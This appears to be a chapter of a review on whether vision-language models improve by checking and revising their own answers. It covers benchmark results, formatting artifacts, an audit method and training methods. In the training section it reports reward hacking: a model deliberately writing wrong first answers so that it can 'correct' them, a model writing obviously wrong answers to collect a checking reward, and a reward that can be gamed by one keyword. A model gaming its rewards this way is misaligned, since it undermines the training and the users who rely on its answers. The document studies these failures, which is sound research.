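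The procedure neither helps nor hurts overall when *d*/*a* equals (*h*/*f*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*. With these values, a plain verdict helps once more than about 20% of the claims are wrong, and MirageCheck helps once more than about 21% are. MirageCheck's threshold is slightly higher, despite its higher balanced accuracy, because its *d*/*a* is slightly lower (1.6 compared with 1.7). Balanced accuracy gives right and wrong claims equal weight, but most drafts contain many more right ones.

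### How many claims are wrong to begin with

Many captions have error rates well below 20%. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared captions written to train image generators. A large Qwen model split the first 64 words of each caption into claims, and two models then judged every claim against the image. For six of the caption sets, the table shows the share of claims each judge found unsupported.

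| Caption set | Qwen judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|
| Danbooru-Florence (anime images) | 21.7% | 23.5% |
| Recap-DataComp | 17.7% | 21.9% |
| PixelProse | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| LAION-pop-Llama | 7.7% | 11.3% |
| The researchers' own captions of CC12M images | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| Short captions by Qwen3-VL | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Only the anime captions exceed 20% according to both judges. If 5% of claims are wrong, the verifier and reviser from the worked example lose 3.6 correct claims per 100 with a plain verdict and 8.7 with MirageCheck. A verifier that catches 60% of the errors would have to flag fewer than 7.4% of the correct claims to break even.

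These figures come from medical verdicts, and a verifier may do better on everyday photographs. But as models produce better drafts, any verifier has fewer errors to fix and more correct claims to damage, so it has to improve as well.

One solution is to check only the types of claim that are often wrong. Suppose a model gets 40% of its counts wrong but only 5% of its colours. Under the same assumptions, MirageCheck would add 10 correct claims per 100 counts but lose almost 9 per 100 colours. Checking only the counts would avoid the loss on colours.

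### Five rounds with the VeriMap models

Jin and colleagues tested what happens when a model uses its own verdicts to revise its answers. They started with 200 answers for each of the 30 combinations of model and medical collection, 6,000 in total. In each turn, the model judged its current answer in a new conversation, then received the verdict and explanation with a request to look at the image again.

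After five turns, the models' average accuracy had fallen from 41.20% to 38.58% with plain feedback and was almost unchanged, at 41.27%, with MirageCheck. The worked example implies that both methods should have clearly improved accuracy, since about 59% of the initial answers were wrong.

Plain feedback corrected only 1.5–5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the collection, while 66.9–96.0% of them ended the loop still wrong but accepted as correct. For every 100 answers, the loop therefore fixed roughly one to three and a half. Since accuracy fell by 2.6 points, it must also have made wrong about three and a half to six of the 41 answers that were initially right.

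Plain feedback hurt some models more than others. On the VQA-RAD collection, it left Qwen3-VL at 34.0% and Phi-4 at 33.5%, compared with 59.5% and 46.0% under MirageCheck. These two results account for nearly half of the average difference between the methods. Both models had rejected many right answers in the single-verdict audit (30% and 36%). HuatuoGPT, which had rejected only 3%, finished at 65.5% with either method; a verifier that rarely rejects answers can't help or hurt much.

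The wording of the feedback may have made matters worse. Models were prompted for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict, which may have led some to change answers that had just passed. It would be safer to stop when the verifier accepts an answer, or to tell the model that it may keep the answer.

MirageCheck more than halved the share of initially wrong answers that the verifier accepted at least once, from 87.7% to 42.7%. Better detection prevented damage, but final accuracy was only 0.07 points above the starting level. This small gain could mean that few answers changed, or that corrections and damage nearly cancelled out.

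### Why the fix rate was so low

The 1.5–5.9% figure covers both flagging and fixing, so *f* is higher. If plain verdicts flagged about 27% of the wrong answers in the first turn alone, the models fixed at most 6–22% of what the verifier flagged, still far below the assumed 70%.

A rejection marks an answer as wrong but usually doesn't identify the right one. The verifier's explanation could supply the missing fact, but here it came from the same model, given the same image. The models also rarely found the right answer on their own. When they answered again without seeing their first attempt, they corrected 13.9% of their errors on yes/no questions and 7.3% on open ones.

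Text-only models also miss most of their own errors, even when the errors appear to be someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in answering mathematics and factual questions. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught 4.3–10.8% of them. They did much better with errors that Tsui had planted, so tests with planted errors can make self-correction look easier than it is.

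A fix rate of 70% is possible with much more informative feedback, such as the human critiques in *VISCO*. GPT-4o fixed at least 76% of the wrong answers with those critiques. A detector that reports two trucks also supplies a replacement for the claim it contradicts. Without such evidence, a much lower fix rate is more realistic. If the fix rate *f* is 0.1 and everything else stays the same, even a draft with 59 wrong claims out of 100 ends up with 0.4 fewer right claims with a plain verdict and 1.1 fewer with MirageCheck.

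### Evidence from text-only models

The debate over self-correction began with text. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Those models are now several generations old, and more recent results are mixed.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their own answers to puzzles, exam questions and word games. The models' average score improved on every benchmark. The paper also reports how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so the shares in the last two columns can be calculated.

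| Task | Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas (SAT) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% → 47.0% | 22% | 7% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

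The logic task is to find true/false values that satisfy a formula. A model can check a proposed solution one clause at a time, as with the equation in the first section, so review fixed most errors and didn't make any correct answers wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning, review changed 13.25% of all Claude Haiku's answers from right to wrong, slightly more than it fixed.

Its result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, shows the effect of base rates. Claude Haiku made 77% of its right answers wrong and fixed only 12% of its wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose by 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant, because 89% of its answers had been wrong to begin with. At the same rates, revising a mostly correct text would add far more errors than it fixed.

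Within the hard reasoning benchmark, sub-tasks with easily checked answers also gained more from review. Two strong language models rated how verifiable each sub-task was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain. In the word game Codenames, which has no single right answer, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored worse.

Detecting an error and correcting it are fairly separate abilities. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected the errors that three older models made on 500 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can correct more errors than it recognises because the correction prompt makes it redo the problem even if it would have judged its answer correct.

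Up to three rounds of checking and solving again raised the share of errors corrected to 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Claude. But Li applied these rounds only to answers known to be wrong, so these figures are not net gains, and the test can't measure how many right answers the rounds would have made wrong.

Li also had the models point out where the error was before correcting it. GPT-3.5 and Claude did worse with these hints, but DeepSeek went from 5 corrections out of 30 to 8, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that hints hurt every model. Thirty errors are too few to show whether hints helped DeepSeek.

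### When better formatting looks like better reasoning

Most benchmarks use a program to extract the final answer from a model's text. If the model reaches its output limit before stating an answer, the program marks the response wrong. Suppose a model correctly counts two trucks but is cut off before writing "2" on the last line. If it writes "2" when asked to review its work, the benchmark records a correction even though its count was the same both times.

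Chen, Qu and Wang separated this effect from real changes by dividing each change in accuracy into two parts, one from cases where the program could read both answers and one from cases where it could read only one. The table gives four of their 29 results, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Total change | Both answers readable | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU (exam questions) | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
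| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA (short factual answers) | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC (school science) | −4.0 | −4.7 | +0.7 |

Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed a readable answer, except on TriviaQA. The two smallest models changed answers more often, usually for the worse. In a less complete test of two much larger models, the apparent gain reached 27.5 points for Tencent's Hy3 on MMLU, but none of it came from cases where both answers were readable.

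The formatting column may include some real corrections, because a model that gives a readable second answer may also have changed its answer. To test this, the researchers kept the models' existing reasoning and forced them to finish it with a readable answer. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, so formatting accounted for most of the gain but perhaps not all of it.

Formatting can also make self-correction look harmful. Qwen3.5-4B seemed to lose 6.8 points on school mathematics when the prompts often caused the review to run out of space, but it gained 1.0 point with better prompts. Some older reports that self-correction does harm could have the same cause.

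An earlier comparison may have the same problem. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested several correction methods on about 100 questions per benchmark. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Chain-of-Verification raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 37.4%. The starting score is below the 25% or so expected from guessing, since GPQA normally offers four options. This suggests that many first answers were unreadable or missing. If so, part of the gain may come from repaired formatting.

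These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Review helps when a model can test an answer against explicit rules, and it can raise the score when most first answers are wrong, even if it spoils many of the right ones. It does little when the model repeats its first judgement, as Huang and colleagues warned and results from the VeriMap loop confirmed for images. Formatting can make review look more helpful or more harmful than it is, and may account for some of the gains that Stav and colleagues found. Claims about a photograph rarely come with rules that a model can apply line by line, so results for logic formulas are a poor guide to reviewing such claims unless a tool supplies the evidence.

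Another option is to accept a revision only when the model has low confidence in its first answer. Chen, Qu and Wang found that for models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, even a perfect choice between the first and revised answers would probably have added no more than 3.6 points over always revising or never revising, whichever was better. The smaller models had more to gain, but their confidence was too poor a guide to which revisions to accept.

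### An audit to run on your own images

The values in the formula depend on the model, the images and the type of claim, so published averages can't settle whether a particular system helps. A small audit can:

1. Collect images from the intended use, and fix the prompts, thresholds and number of rounds in advance. Use other images for tuning.
2. Generate the drafts and split them into claims. Have people label each claim right, wrong or uncertain without seeing the verifier's verdicts.
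3. Run the procedure, recording which claims the verifier flags. Label the final text in the same way, including any new claims.
4. Count how many wrong claims became right, how many stayed wrong, how many right claims stayed right and how many became wrong. Count deletions separately.
5. List the facts that a good description of each image should contain, and measure how many the text covers before and after revision.
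6. Give a simpler method the same budget and compare the results.

How "uncertain" claims are counted can change the estimated effect of verification. In a study by Oh and colleagues, people checked a sample of claims without knowing which system had written them. For the researchers' own captions, they chose "uncertain" in 22 of 111 judgements (19.8%) and never called a claim wrong. Counting the uncertain claims as wrong would put the error rate close to the break-even point in the worked example, while leaving them out would put it near zero, where the same verifier would clearly do harm. It is best to report uncertain claims separately and calculate the result both ways.

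A second person should label at least some of the claims, to show how often careful people disagree. Using a model to label claims instead of people is risky when errors are rare. The two model judges used by Oh and colleagues agreed with people on about 85% of the claims that people could settle, with a margin of roughly 10 points. If only 5% of claims are wrong, a judge that mislabels 15% of them would make more labeling mistakes than there are wrong claims.

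As an invented example, suppose 360 claims remain after setting the uncertain ones aside, of which 54 are wrong:

| Before revision | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 306 right | 291 | 6 | 9 |
| 54 wrong | 15 | 30 | 9 |

The share of right claims rises from 85.0% to 89.5%, but their number stays at 306 because the procedure corrects 15 claims, spoils six right ones and deletes nine others that were right. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the use. Someone worried about false statements would welcome the drop from 54 to 36, unless they needed one of the nine deleted facts. If those nine were minor details, coverage of the essential facts listed in step 5 would not fall.

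The recorded flags show which part of the system to improve. If the verifier misses most errors, it needs a better question or a different tool. If it finds them but the reviser seldom fixes them, the reviser needs evidence that contains the correct value. If the reviser damages too many correct claims, it may help to raise the threshold for changes or explicitly allow the reviser to keep a flagged claim.

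Small audits can give misleading estimates, especially when errors are rare. In 400 claims with a 5% error rate, only 20 are wrong, so the estimate of *d* could be off by about 20 points in either direction. Finding 100 wrong claims would halve that margin. Even if revision corrected and spoiled claims equally often on average, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 corrected and 6 spoiled about 8% of the time. Errors in the same caption are often related, which makes the real uncertainty larger, so the calculation should resample whole images instead of single claims.

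The equal-compute comparison instead tests whether the same computation could achieve more if used differently. Checking the seven loading-dock claims with a factored Chain-of-Verification took 17 model calls. For a short answer, the obvious alternative is majority voting. For a caption, the model could write several drafts and keep the claims that appear in most of them. One answer from a more capable model is also a fair comparison if it takes similar time or money.

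A simple change of prompt can improve accuracy about as much as an elaborate procedure. Tie and colleagues found that Chain-of-Verification raised models' average accuracy on school mathematics from 86.5% to 92.2%, while asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 92.0%.

A stricter verifier should also be compared with a control that rejects the same number of claims at random. Jin and colleagues included such a control for MirageCheck on one collection, but the numbers of rejections don't seem to match. The reported rates imply that the control withdrew about 9% of all acceptances, while MirageCheck withdrew 44% of the acceptances of false claims and 19% of the acceptances of true ones.

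Length and readability also need controls. Oh and colleagues compared only the first 64 words of each caption so that longer captions would not have room for more claims. An audit of short answers should report both accuracy and the share of answers that a program can read, before and after revision. If that share changes, the audit should split the result as Chen, Qu and Wang did.

Counting separately for each type of claim is also useful, since a total near zero can hide large differences between types. If checking makes truck counts more accurate but colours less accurate, the simplest fix is to stop checking colours.

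## Training a model to check and correct itself

Prompting can only draw on abilities a model already has, and in the VeriMap loop it fixed at most 5.9% of wrong answers. Researchers have therefore tried training models to check and correct their own answers. An early example is Volcano (2023), a single model that Lee, Park and colleagues trained to critique its draft, revise it and decide which version to keep. The systems below all start from open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

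### Too few corrections to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. This can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the sampled answers, and successful corrections rarely do. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added the word "Wait" to answers by Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking so that the model would reconsider them. The model changed a wrong answer to a right one in 0.3% of cases and did the reverse in 0.2%. When they prompted the model to correct itself during training, the share of successful corrections stayed below 1%. At a rate of 0.3%, a set of eight samples has about a 2% chance of containing a successful correction.

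The method assembles corrections from answers the model has already written. The model first learns to write two complete attempts in one response, separated by a marker. It then writes eight such responses to each question, and the method combines every first attempt with every second attempt, giving 64 pairs.

Suppose a model is asked how many trucks are at the dock, and the correct answer is "two". In five of its eight responses both attempts say "three", and in the other three both say "two". None of these responses contains a correction, but pairing every first attempt with every second attempt gives 64 pairs, and in 5 × 3 = 15 of them "two" follows "three". Training keeps the eight original responses and adds eight of the new pairs, balancing successes and failures and favouring corrections.

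Rewarding corrections can also teach a model to make errors it can then correct. In one test, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earned 1 point, while two right attempts earned 0.75. After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason correctly, write a wrong first answer anyway and then "correct" it. Ding and colleagues therefore start by training only the second attempt. Later they also train the first attempt, but only when both attempts are right or both are wrong.

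| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 8 samples per question | 66.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 16 samples per question | 70.7 |
| Two attempts, without the added pairs | 67.4 |
| Two attempts, with randomly chosen pairs | 68.6 |
| Two attempts, with balanced pairs | **71.7** |

Choosing the pairs well matters. But ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 samples gained 8.5 points, compared with 9.5 for this method, so the method's main advantage is that each training step took 28% less time. The benchmarks cover mathematics, charts and general visual questions, but not long captions.

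Pairing also needs at least one correct response. If the model counts the trailer as a truck in all eight responses, none of them can serve as a second attempt with the right answer, "two", so the method cannot build a correction.

### Backing up in the middle of a sentence

Most correction methods check a draft only after it is finished. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduces REVERSE, a method that trains models to check each phrase as they write it. This can catch an invented object, such as a clipboard, before the model adds a sentence about the papers on it.

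The model's training data contains 1.3 million examples with 6.8 million answers, of which 2.9 million are wrong. The images and right answers come from the data used to train LLaVA-1.5. Simple rules generate the wrong counts and wrong yes/no answers. For most longer answers, GPT-4o-mini replaces a phrase, such as "a red plastic cup", with a plausible but wrong alternative, such as "a green glass bottle".

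A special marker opens each important phrase, and a closing marker labels the phrase confident or unconfident. Examples with a wrong phrase stop at the "unconfident" marker. The training objective excludes the words of the wrong phrase, so the model learns to label the error without learning to write it.

Suppose the model has written "A woman in a green jacket is holding a clipboard":

1. After "a clipboard", the model gives the "unconfident" marker a probability of 0.02. This exceeds the threshold of 0.003.
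2. The system goes back to the last confident phrase, "a green jacket", and the model continues from there with more randomness. A hint in the prompt now lists "a clipboard" as potentially incorrect.
3. If the model writes "a tablet" and the marker's probability is 0.001, the system keeps the phrase.
4. After ten failed attempts, the system goes back to the last punctuation mark. After 50, it returns the text with a warning that it found an error it couldn't correct.

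The threshold is low because the "unconfident" marker rarely gets a high probability, even when it follows an invented object. Wu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.003 for the two LLaVA models and 0.01 for Qwen, and also tried 0.0003 with the LLaVA models. The CHAIR scores below come from 500 COCO images, and the share of real objects covered comes from AMBER.

| Model | Threshold | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per mention | Real objects covered |
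|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | original model | 50.0% | 15.4% | 51.0% |
| | 0.003 | 37.0% | 10.3% | 52.2% |
| | 0.0003 | 13.6% | 6.1% | 26.9% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | original model | 52.0% | 14.4% | 53.1% |
| | 0.003 | 42.4% | 12.2% | 54.8% |
| | 0.0003 | 25.2% | 8.4% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | comparison model | 45.8% | 12.2% | 51.7% |
| | 0.01 | 39.4% | 10.5% | 51.5% |

At the standard thresholds, captions contained fewer invented objects and covered about as many real ones. The stricter threshold is much less attractive. A rough calculation from the AMBER averages for LLaVA-1.5 suggests that, for every 100 real objects in the images, captions at that threshold contain about two fewer invented objects but also 25 fewer real ones.

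Both parts of the method contribute. On AMBER, training alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR per mention from 7.8% to 7.2%, and backing up lowered it further to 6.0%. However, HA-DPO, an earlier training method with no checking step, scored 38.2% per caption on the COCO test, well within REVERSE's 95% confidence interval of 32.9% to 41.5%.

Some HaloQuest questions rest on a false premise, some ask for information the image doesn't contain, and the rest are answerable but visually difficult. The table gives accuracy in percent.

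| Model | Threshold | All questions | False premise | Missing information | Visually difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | original model | 22.6 | 17.1 | 10.7 | 39.5 |
| | 0.003 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 31.5 |
| | 0.0003 | 32.3 | 29.4 | 58.8 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | comparison model | 33.5 | 25.4 | 26.4 | 51.6 |
| | 0.01 | 45.1 | 42.9 | 55.5 | 41.8 |

REVERSE made the models better at recognising unanswerable questions but worse at answering difficult ones. Some of the improvement comes from an extra prompt. When REVERSE left a reply blank, Wu and colleagues asked again and told the model to point out the false premise or missing information. They tested the other methods with only the benchmark's own prompts.

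Backing up also did little for yes/no questions, where there are few alternatives to try. LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 of 85.9 on POPE both with and without REVERSE. Wu and colleagues add that their training data contains few unanswerable questions, may carry biases from GPT-4o-mini, and inherits known biases about gender, race and geography from COCO.

### Learning when to accept an answer

For short answers, the main decision is whether to accept the first attempt or try again. Zhu and colleagues trained a system called MOTIVE to make this decision. Since no single prompt had been best in their earlier comparison, MOTIVE uses all five direct yes/no prompts and averages the probabilities that the answer passes to get a reliability score. It accepts an answer that scores at least 0.5 and otherwise tries again, up to three answers in total. In one example about a table of company figures, the model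 read the wrong section, then the wrong year, then the right cell. The scores were 0.27, 0.44 and 0.82, so MOTIVE accepted only the last answer.

Training combines the usual reward for right answers with three penalties on the scores. The first applies to each view separately and grows as the view's probability moves away from 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The second applies the same penalty to the average of these probabilities. The third is the squared error of that average, so a right answer gets a penalty of 0.16 if its average is 0.6 but only 0.01 if it is 0.9. The reward also falls by 0.05 for every retry.

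The table gives averages over five benchmarks. The arrows compare ordinary self-verification with MOTIVE.

| Model | Accuracy without checking | Accuracy | Correct verdicts | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.1% | 57.5% → 63.1% | 68.9% → 77.5% | 2.58 → 2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.5% | 63.6% → 68.6% | 72.3% → 79.7% | 2.46 → 2.23 |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.5% | 59.4% → 65.2% | 70.1% → 78.5% | 2.53 → 2.26 |

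It isn't clear how much of this comes from better checking. The paper compares these models with models trained only to answer, but all 15 of the answer-only scores are identical to those of the untrained models. Training is unlikely to have left every score unchanged, so that row of the table probably repeats the untrained results.

The share of correct verdicts also combines false acceptance and false rejection, while the net-change formula requires a separate rate for each. The number of attempts suggests that false rejection is still common. On ScienceQA, the untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 80% of questions correctly, yet MOTIVE averaged 2.14 attempts. With a maximum of three attempts, it must have retried at least 57% of the questions, so it probably rejected many right answers. A retry rate that high is hard to reconcile with the reported 86% verdict accuracy on the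 same benchmark.

Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, use the verdict to choose among several answers. Their method, ADPO, trains a model to write an answer followed by a score between 0 and 1. Two simpler rewards failed:

- **Paying for a correct verdict on each answer.** Most answers became correct during training, so a high score was usually the safe choice. Within 17 training steps, nearly every answer received a score of 1.
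- **Adding the answering and checking rewards together.** The model learned to write an obviously wrong answer and give it a low score, which earned the checking reward.

ADPO instead rewards the order of the scores. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and a wrong one scores 0.7. The 0.9 answer scores above the wrong one, so it earns a reward of 1, while the 0.6 answer scores below it and earns 0. The wrong answer scores below one of the two correct answers, so it earns 0.5. ADPO also keeps the answering and checking rewards separate, so that the answering reward changes only how the model writes answers and the checking reward changes only how it writes scores.

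On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions with images, Qwen2-VL-7B's single-answer accuracy was nearly the same with ADPO (62.4%) as with ordinary reinforcement learning (62.2%). With eight answers per question, picking the one with the highest ADPO score gave 65.0%, compared with 62.9% for a majority vote among answers from the ordinarily trained model. When models without this training chose among their own answers, as described earlier, they usually did worse than voting, so training can make a model's own verdict more useful. ADPO took 2.6 seconds per question, while voting took 2.1 and a separate judging pass took 5.6.

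### Checking what a tool returns

A model that uses a detector also needs to notice when the detector is wrong. In *Think, Look, and Revise*, Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026) train this skill in ReVISE, a system that can call an object detector, a zoom tool, an edge detector and a depth estimator. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the training examples, in which a model accepts a good result, repeats a search with a better query, or ignores a failed tool and relies on its own view of the image. In other examples, the model practises checking without tools. If a detector returned three trucks at the loading dock, the model could notice that one box contains a trailer and search again for "truck with a driver's cab".

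One part of the reward crudely depends on whether a response contains the word "re-examine". A response with the word scores 1 if its final answer is right and -1 if it is wrong, while a response without the word scores 0. A model that is right more than half the time can therefore raise its average reward by always writing "re-examine", whether or not it checks anything. Another part rewards the model for improving on its first object location, which could encourage a poor first guess, much as the reward for corrections did in the test by Ding and colleagues.

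| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary training, no tools | ReVISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench (counting) | 76.5% | 86.9% | **92.9%** |
| CV-Bench (counts, positions and depth) | 74.4% | 83.3% | **86.2%** |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | **52.0%** | 51.9% | 50.8% |
| MathVista | **68.1%** | 63.2% | 65.2% |

ReVISE did best on counting and spatial questions, where its tools supply useful evidence. Ordinary training without tools accounted for about 10 points of its 16-point gain on CountBench. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that training for visual detail made the model slightly worse at questions that depend more on knowledge and abstract reasoning.

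### Costs, new images and blind spots

All these methods require access to a model's parameters and a new round of training for each base model. Training LLaVA-1.5 with REVERSE took 24 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors. The training examples also need known answers or reliable corruptions, which are easy to produce for counts and multiple-choice questions but harder for relations or events in a long caption.

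The gains don't transfer evenly to other tests. REVERSE lowered Qwen's CHAIR per mention from 12.2% to 10.5% on COCO, but only from 7.7% to 7.5% on AMBER, which is within the margin of error. ADPO beat voting with eight answers by 2.1 points on MathVista, which resembled its training data, and by 1.0 on MMMU, which didn't. A developer working with depot cameras or medical scans would therefore need new tests and probably new training examples.

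Training can remove some blind spots because the labels contain information the model lacked. If the model often calls tablets clipboards, labelled examples can train it to treat that phrase as less reliable. But REVERSE leaves the vision encoder unchanged, so it can't recover details that the encoder loses. It also misses many errors. In 37% of its AMBER descriptions, no phrase crossed the threshold, yet about 5.1% of the objects mentioned in those descriptions were invented, only somewhat below the 7.2% average for all descriptions.

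Qiu and colleagues tested whether a trained verifier also works on other models' answers by swapping answerers and verifiers. When the ADPO model chose among eight of its own answers to each MathVista question, its accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 62.3% when the untrained model chose among the same answers. The ADPO verifier did slightly worse than the untrained model on answers from the other two models. On phone-control tasks, however, it raised the untrained model's success rate from 54.3% to 64.7%. Training may therefore teach a general checking skill for some tasks, but only how to recognise the model's own mistakes for others.

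### Errors that people miss

A reader who can see the image will catch some of the remaining errors, so it matters which errors training removes. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed 40 volunteers images with short descriptions and gave them 15 seconds to find any wrong word. Five people judged each description. An error counted as obvious if at least four of them found it. It counted as elusive if at most two found it, or if three did and the median response took more than 12 seconds.

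In a picture of a boat under clouds, everyone noticed that "cloudless" was wrong, but only one in five noticed that the boat wasn't made of wood. The median response to the false claim about wood took 2.3 seconds, so many people seem to have accepted it without looking closely. At the loading dock, people would probably notice a wrong truck count, but they could miss that the "clipboard" is a tablet if it is small in the picture.

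The researchers also found that the two kinds of error produce somewhat different activations inside a model. For each kind, they compared the model's activations for false and accurate descriptions, then removed the part that distinguished them. Removing the part identified from obvious errors cut the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-3B by 32% on obvious errors and 25% on elusive ones. In general, each removal worked best on the kind of error it was based on. "Hallucination rate" here means the probability of a wrong verdict on a supplied description, so the result concerns checking descriptions more than writing them.

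Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, then tested how reinforcement learning affects errors in a model's own descriptions. They trained one version of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B with a reward for accuracy alone. The other version received an extra penalty for wrong answers, weighted by the share of people who had missed the error. The weight was 0.8 if only 20% had spotted the error and zero if everyone had. The penalty increased whenever the weighted error rate exceeded a set limit.

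Ten people then judged 100 false sentences from each version without knowing which model had written them. The first two columns of figures give the models' accuracy on test questions about obvious and elusive errors.

| Version | Obvious errors | Elusive errors | False sentences people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.4% | 32.7% | 70.0% |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 80.6% | 56.8% | 60.0% |
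| Larger penalty for elusive errors | 82.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Accuracy-only training reduced both obvious and elusive errors, but people caught fewer of the errors that remained. One likely reason is that training removed a larger share of the obvious errors. The error rate fell from 47% to 19% on questions where errors are obvious and from 67% to 43% on questions where they are elusive, so elusive errors made up more of the remaining errors.

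The human test is small and covers one model, and chance could explain part of the ten-point drop. The model was also prompted to make bold guesses about unclear details, which probably produced more elusive errors than ordinary use would.

Readers can miss more errors even when a model makes fewer. The number they miss is the number of errors times the share they fail to catch. Accuracy-only training raised that share from 30% to 40%, so errors would have to fall by more than a quarter for readers to miss fewer. On the researchers' own test questions, the share of wrong answers fell by 42%, from 39% to 23%, which is enough. On COCO captions, however, the share with an invented object fell only from 29.6% to 28.8%. If readers missed errors in those captions at the same rates, they would miss about 30% more after training.
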